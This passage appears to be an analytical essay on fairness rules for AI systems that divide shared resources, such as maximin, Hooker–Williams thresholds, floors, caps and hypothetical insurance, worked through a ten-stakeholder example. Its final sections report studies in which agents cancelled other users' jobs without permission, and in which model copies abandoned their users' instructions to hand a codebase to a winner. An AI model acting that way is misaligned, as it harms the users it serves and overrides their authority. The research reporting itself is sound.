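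The researchers compared each person's answers with three kinds of rule. They found that 33% of people gave answers that fitted limited aggregation, as in Voorhoeve's principle of relevant claims, 12% leximin, and 12% rules that always add up benefits, such as the sum rule and the γ family. The remaining 44% gave answers that fitted none of these, mostly because they gave paraplegia and the fatal disorder equal priority even though they rated the disorder as clearly worse.

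The patients with the fatal disorder are the worst off, and each would also gain more from a cure than anyone with paraplegia or a nail disease, because it would save their life. Leximin fitted only 12% of participants even in these favourable conditions. A closer test would offer the dying patients only one more week of life, as in Harsanyi's case of the cancer patient with pneumonia, and ask participants whether that should outweigh curing paraplegia in others.

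*Are there irrelevant utilities* (2023) found that people sometimes preferred a coin flip that gave those at risk of harm equal chances over the option with the best total result, depending on how much value the coin flip would sacrifice. This suggests some support for the equal lottery as a benchmark, but also a limit to what people would give up for it.

### Whether these judgments should guide an AI system

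Luptakova and Voorhoeve give two reasons to take the public's judgments seriously. First, many philosophers test principles against confident judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure, so if nearly everyone rejects what a rule implies, that counts against the rule. Second, institutions that set health priorities act in the public's name and spend its money, so their legitimacy depends partly on whether people find their principles reasonable. In 1990, for example, a commission in the US state of Oregon ranked treatments by cost-effectiveness and placed tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis. An AI system that allocated public resources would also need to be justified to the public, but one that a private group had agreed to use might need to be justified only to the group's members.

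Sceptics reply that the judgments may be mistaken. *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism* argues that psychology can't prove utilitarianism correct but can cast doubt on some of the intuitions people use against it. One possible source of error is a mental shortcut. When two groups face harms that seem similar but differ greatly in size, people may ignore that difference and save the larger group. In one experiment, this shortcut led to choices that no standard theory of justice could support.

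Wording also affects people's answers. In American surveys that Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, some people gave equal priority to two groups of the same size even though one had a clearly worse condition. When the question was which group would benefit more, 43% did so, compared with 12% when the researchers reminded them that the other group would go untreated. A designer could therefore get noticeably different objectives from the same public by changing the survey's wording.

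These doubts don't favour any particular rule, and a designer who ignored all judgments about cases would have little basis for choosing one. It seems more reasonable to give extra weight to judgments that survive reflection. Weidinger and colleagues argue this for choices made behind the veil of ignorance, since people often kept to those choices when they had a selfish reason to change. But the participants reflected on a game in which helping the disadvantaged worked fairly well. They might have changed their minds after seeing a case in which nine people lose almost everything so that the tenth can gain slightly.

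People disagree, so even reliable judgments would have to be combined. No pattern in the British health survey had majority support, and following the most common one would mean choosing an aggregation rule by vote. The hard-to-help stakeholder is a minority of one and could easily lose that vote. Baum's questions about whose views count and how to combine them therefore also apply to views about fairness.

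Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can inform this kind of moral question without settling it. The most informative experiment on capture would probably show people the divisions instead of naming the rules. Participants could see how each division would affect all ten stakeholders, then choose whether the hard-to-help tenth stakeholder should get 92 of the 100 units, 53, 10 or none.

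## Limiting what one stakeholder can claim

If designers can't find a rule that is safe in both versions of the ten-stakeholder example, they could keep a rule they like but limit how far they follow it, or they could give up the shared objective and let each person have their own AI system. "Utility" here means welfare, measured on one scale for everyone, except when we discuss personal AI systems, which serve their users' preferences.

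### Switching rules at a set gap

Hooker and Williams (2012), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, propose using maximin while people are fairly close together and the sum rule once the gap between them is too large. For two people and a gap of Δ, the system maximises

2 × min{u₁, u₂} + Δ, if |u₁ − u₂| ≤ Δ,

u₁ + u₂, otherwise.

The extra Δ in the first line stops the score from jumping at the switch. If Δ is 10, levels of 4 and 9 score 18, levels of 3 and 12 score 16, and levels of 3 and 20 score 23. A loss to the worse-off person therefore raises the score only if it puts the other person far enough ahead.

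Hooker and Williams have a hard-to-help patient in mind, whose treatment could demand too much from others. For n people, they maximise

(n − 1)Δ + n × u_min + the sum of max{0, uᵢ − u_min − Δ},

where u_min is the lowest level. Everyone within Δ of the lowest level counts as if they were at that level. They also allow for groups whose members must all get the same amount. If the nine are such a group, the rule gives these results:

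| Gap Δ | Units for a hard-to-help tenth | Units for a utility monster |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10.1 | 0 | 100 |
| 10.1 to 9,889 | 91.7 | 100 |
| Above 9,889 | 91.7 | 0.11 |

No value of Δ prevents capture in both versions, and values in the middle row allow it in both. The rule never produces a compromise here because everyone's returns are constant. With diminishing returns, it sometimes would.

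If the nine don't have to get the same amount, an ordinary stakeholder can capture the rule. In the hard-to-help version with Δ at 5, giving each of the nine 11.1 units scores 100, but giving all 100 units to one of them scores 140. This happens because the rule violates the Pigou–Dalton principle when there are three or more people, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) points out.

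Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Combining Leximax Fairness and Efficiency in a Mathematical Programming Model*, describe another fault, which they found common in practice. When someone can gain very little, the rule gives that person what it can and then ignores differences among the other disadvantaged people. For example, if the tenth can't gain anything and Δ is above 100, the rule permits wasting the whole budget, just as maximin does. They fix this by replacing maximin with leximin and setting people's levels one at a time, starting from the lowest.

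Hooker and Williams call the choice of Δ "clearly judgemental". They suggest calculating typical allocations for several values and letting stakeholders pick the results they find least objectionable. Δ has the same units as utility, such as years of healthy life, so people can discuss what it means. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017), which adapts the rule to matching kidney donors with patients, also leaves the choice of Δ to policymakers.

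Chen and Hooker mention an older rule that switches in the opposite direction, from the sum to maximin once inequality becomes excessive. One way to extend it to ten people is Tungodden and Vallentyne's method, which counts welfare only up to a fixed margin above the lowest level. A margin of 10 prevents capture by the utility monster as well as by the hard-to-help tenth person. The monster gets 0.21 units of the resource, which give it 21 units of welfare, compared with 1,000 from an equal share. The method still fails if the tenth person starts far below the others.

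Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times and those most likely to survive in a crisis. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) shows that switching between such rules at a fixed level of welfare can produce a contradiction. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator, which would raise a weak patient's chance of survival from 20% to 30% or a strong patient's from 50% to 75%. In a crisis, the hospital measures welfare by the average of the two patients' chances, and in normal times by the lower of the two. It defines a crisis as welfare below 40%. The crisis measure favors treating the strong patient, but the average would then be 47.5%, which is too high for a crisis. The normal measure favors treating the weak patient, but the lower chance would then be 30%, which is too low for normal times.

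Echenique and colleagues avoid this by raising the weight on the worst-off person gradually as welfare rises, and requiring the weight to match the welfare level that results. In their simplest version the weight equals the welfare level, which gives a score of

average / (1 + average − lowest).

The strong patient gets the ventilator, by 0.373 to 0.364. Weak patients come first if there are more ventilators or fewer weak patients. In the ten-stakeholder example, the formula gives the same results as the sum rule if welfare is rescaled so that 1 is the most anyone could get. The hard-to-help tenth stakeholder gets nothing and the utility monster gets everything, because people who start with nothing are always in a crisis.

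### Giving priority only below a floor

Sufficientarians think that what matters is whether people have enough. They give priority to anyone below a floor and none to anyone above it. One version of this view tries to bring as many people as possible up to the floor. If the system then uses whatever is left to maximise total welfare, the hard-to-help stakeholder's share depends on the floor in a strange way:

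| Floor, in units of welfare | Units for the tenth | Units for each of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 11.1 |

The tenth person captures the rule when the floor is 0.9. If the floor is raised to 1, the system can no longer bring all ten people up to it, so it leaves the tenth below the floor.

Minimising the total shortfall below the floor avoids this, because someone who can't reach the floor still counts. As with the poverty line, a floor of 10 leads to equal shares of 100 units. But if the budget grows to 1,000 units, the nine reach the floor with 90 units between them, and the other 910 go to the tenth, who ends at 9.1, still below the floor. Each of the nine then has 10 units of welfare, when an equal share would have given them 100. A floor that is fair with a small budget can therefore allow capture with a larger one, because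 everything left over goes to the tenth until they reach the floor.

*The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy* (Nakada and Sakamoto, 2024) studies rules with several thresholds. Extra thresholds would not help nine of ten stakeholders if shortfalls below the lowest threshold always took priority, because the tenth might never rise above it.

A floor protects people from a utility monster only up to the level of the floor. If 100 units are divided among the monster and nine other people, with a floor of 1 unit each, a system that maximises total welfare above the floor gives the nine 1 unit each and the monster 91. With a floor of 10, everyone gets 10 units.

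### Caps and equal budgets

A simpler approach is to cap the share of the resource that anyone can receive. With maximin and a 20% cap, the hard-to-help tenth stakeholder gets 20 units and the other nine get 8.9 each. The nine keep 89% of the welfare they would have under an equal split, while the tenth gets 0.2 units of welfare instead of the 0.92 it would get under maximin alone. With the sum rule and the same cap, a utility monster gets 20 units of the resource, which give it 2,000 units of welfare. This is one-fifth of what it would have without the cap, and the other nine have 80 units to share.

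But the sum rule doesn't require the nine to share those units equally. If four of them gain even slightly more per unit than the other five, those four and the monster get 20 units each and the other five get nothing. A cap therefore prevents capture by one person but not by a small group. A guaranteed minimum of 8 units each is safer, because nobody can get more than 28 units or lose more than a fifth of an equal share.

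Both limits apply to amounts of the resource, so designers can enforce them without comparing people's welfare. They also reduce the reward for lying. Someone who falsely claims to be hard to help gets 20 units under the capped rule, compared with 91.7 under plain maximin. But a person who registers as two stakeholders would get two caps, so designers need a reliable list of stakeholders.

Designers could also give everyone an equal budget to spend. With one resource, this is the same as equal division, but with several, people can choose whatever helps them most. Suppose there are 50 hours of nursing and 50 of physiotherapy, and each hour costs the same. The nine gain 1 unit of welfare from an hour of either, but the tenth gains 0.01 from nursing and 1 from physiotherapy. If everyone can buy 10 hours, the tenth buys only physiotherapy and gains 10 units of welfare, instead of 5.05 from 5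 hours of each, and nobody else loses anything. Equal budgets work well for someone who benefits little from one service but much from another, but they do nothing for a person whom no available service helps much.

### Dworkin's hypothetical insurance

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested asking how much insurance people would have bought against a disability if they hadn't known whether they would have one. Everyone would start with the same purchasing power and would know their own attitudes to risk but not their talents. The insurance they would have chosen would determine what the disabled person receives.

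*Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2004) models insurance bought by two people before they know who they will be. One will be Andrea, and the other will be Bob, who is disabled and needs twice as much wealth as Andrea to be equally well off. They choose between gambles by expected utility, where utility is the square root of wealth and Bob's wealth is halved to convert it to its equivalent for Andrea. They trade contracts that pay out depending on who they turn out to be. In equilibrium, Bob ends up with a third of the total wealth and Andrea with two-thirds. The insurance gives Bob less than an equal split would because people who aren't very cautious prefer to have more money in the case where they would benefit more from it.

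The same calculation for ten stakeholders gives the same divisions as the γ family, with γ now measuring people's aversion to risk. The level of risk aversion in the example of Andrea and Bob corresponds to a γ of 0.5. At that level, a tenth stakeholder who is hard to help gets 0.11 units, while one who is a utility monster gets 91.7. People would in effect bet on becoming the monster, and nine out of ten would lose. Only people with a γ above 1 would buy enough insurance to give a hard-to-help tenth stakeholder more than an equal share.

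Insurance explains why it may be reasonable not to give the tenth person most of the budget. Few people would pay for a policy that gave them 92 units of nearly useless care in one case and took away nine-tenths of their welfare in every other. But the same reasoning gives Bob less than half the wealth, even though extra money would help him considerably.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer conclude that justice needs more than impartiality. They add solidarity, roughly the idea that people should gain or lose together when circumstances change, and a minimal kind of priority, under which a disabled person gets at least as much wealth as an able one. The rules that meet all three conditions equalise some index of wealth and welfare. These rules range from equal wealth, which gives the hard-to-help tenth 10 units, to equal welfare, which gives them 91.7, so the three conditions permit capture but don't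 require it.

### Whether a cap wrongs disabled people

A cap applies to everyone, but in practice it restricts only those with unusual needs, and many of them will be disabled. They did nothing to cause those needs. One reply is that a 20% cap still allows a disabled person twice an equal share, which is more than Moreno-Ternero and Roemer's minimal priority requires. Another is that other stakeholders didn't choose their needs either, and some may need care that would help them far more.

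This reply is weaker when extra care would help the disabled person substantially. Under maximin, a 20% cap limits anyone who gains less than about 0.44 units of welfare per unit of the resource. Without the cap, someone who gains 0.1 would receive 52.6 units and reach a welfare level of 5.3, the same as everyone else. The cap leaves that person at 2 and raises the others to 8.9. Many people would consider this unjust, and it is not the kind of case that made maximin look absurd. Designers could exempt essential care from the cap, or apply the cap only to care whose benefit is very small, but they would then need to judge how much each person gains, which a simple cap lets them avoid.

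Another objection is that the problem comes from dividing such a small budget among so few people. Suppose one person in 10,000 is hard to help, and the budget is still 10 units per person. Maximin gives that person about 990 units and brings everyone to a level of 9.9, so the others lose only 1% of an equal share. A 20% cap would never apply. Insurance normally pools risk in this way, and doing so meets the disabled person's claim without capture. Pooling helps less if one person in ten is hard to help throughout the population, because the claims then grow in proportion to the budget.

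### Giving each user their own model

Limits of this kind are unnecessary if people don't have to share an objective. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models should learn each user's preferences instead of pooled ones. A pooled model serves a user poorly on formality, detail and style if that user is in the minority on all three. On LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks, personalised models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

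Gârbacea calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning some users gain and nobody loses. She accepts that it could trap people in filter bubbles or help a model manipulate them. She proposes keeping the same safety limits for all users while letting other behaviour vary.

The Pareto claim is plausible for matters of style, because giving one user formal answers takes nothing from other users, so there is nothing for a single stakeholder to capture. But it fails when ten personal assistants each request nursing hours for their own user from a shared pool of 100. Each additional hour for one user leaves one less for the others, and something outside the ten assistants has to decide who gets it.

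*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator acting for everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent, in four settings where users share a resource. Researchers shared a computing budget, programmers shared a queue for merging code, patients shared a clinic's calendar, and personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings. The teams did worse in all four settings, even when the agents could send one another messages.

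With Claude Opus 5 and a shared computing budget, the team achieved 30% of the best possible result, or 7% without messages, and the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the proportion that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, because the score measured the total value of completed work. A high score could therefore hide serious losses for individual users. The experiments did not include a utility monster or anyone who was hard to help.

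Another experiment suggests that agents may underuse a shared resource simply because they reason alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could together complete up to eight jobs. With the model Sol, groups completed 6.0 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when all nine agents saw the same number in their instructions and rose to 7.25 when each agent saw a different number.

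Better coordination doesn't guarantee that everyone gets a share. In research by Anthropic, quoted in the online post *patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, several copies of the model Mythos 5 had conflicting goals for one codebase. They held a tournament to see whose program performed best, and the losers abandoned their own users' instructions and handed the codebase to the winner, so one user got everything. Choosing by performance in this way resembles the sum rule.

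### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also reject the idea of one objective for everybody. They want many AI systems, each following standards that suit its social role and that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on, rather than just serving its user's preferences. A system that schedules nursing would follow the norms of a good scheduler, much as a human in that job would.

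*Worse Together* offers some support for this approach, even where a resource is scarce. When the researchers told the patients' agents to follow stricter booking procedures and act on information from other callers, Opus 5's successful booking rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, without those instructions, achieved 84.3%. In the code-merging setting, Opus 5 agents that had the release manager's order of priority did about as well as a team with a leader. Separate agents can therefore share a resource well if they follow common standards. But the researchers wrote these standards themselves, so the results don't show whether users with opposed interests would agree to them.

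A standard that required the scheduler to allocate the 100 nursing hours fairly would be too vague. It would have to state how much priority to give the tenth stakeholder, who is hard to help, and the ten would disagree about that for the same reasons as before. The nine could reasonably reject maximin, and the tenth could reject a standard that gave them nothing. All ten might accept a 20% cap, since the nine would give up only 1.1 units each. But if every stakeholder has to agree, each has a veto, and the standard they agree on will depend on what would happen to the nursing hours without an agreement.
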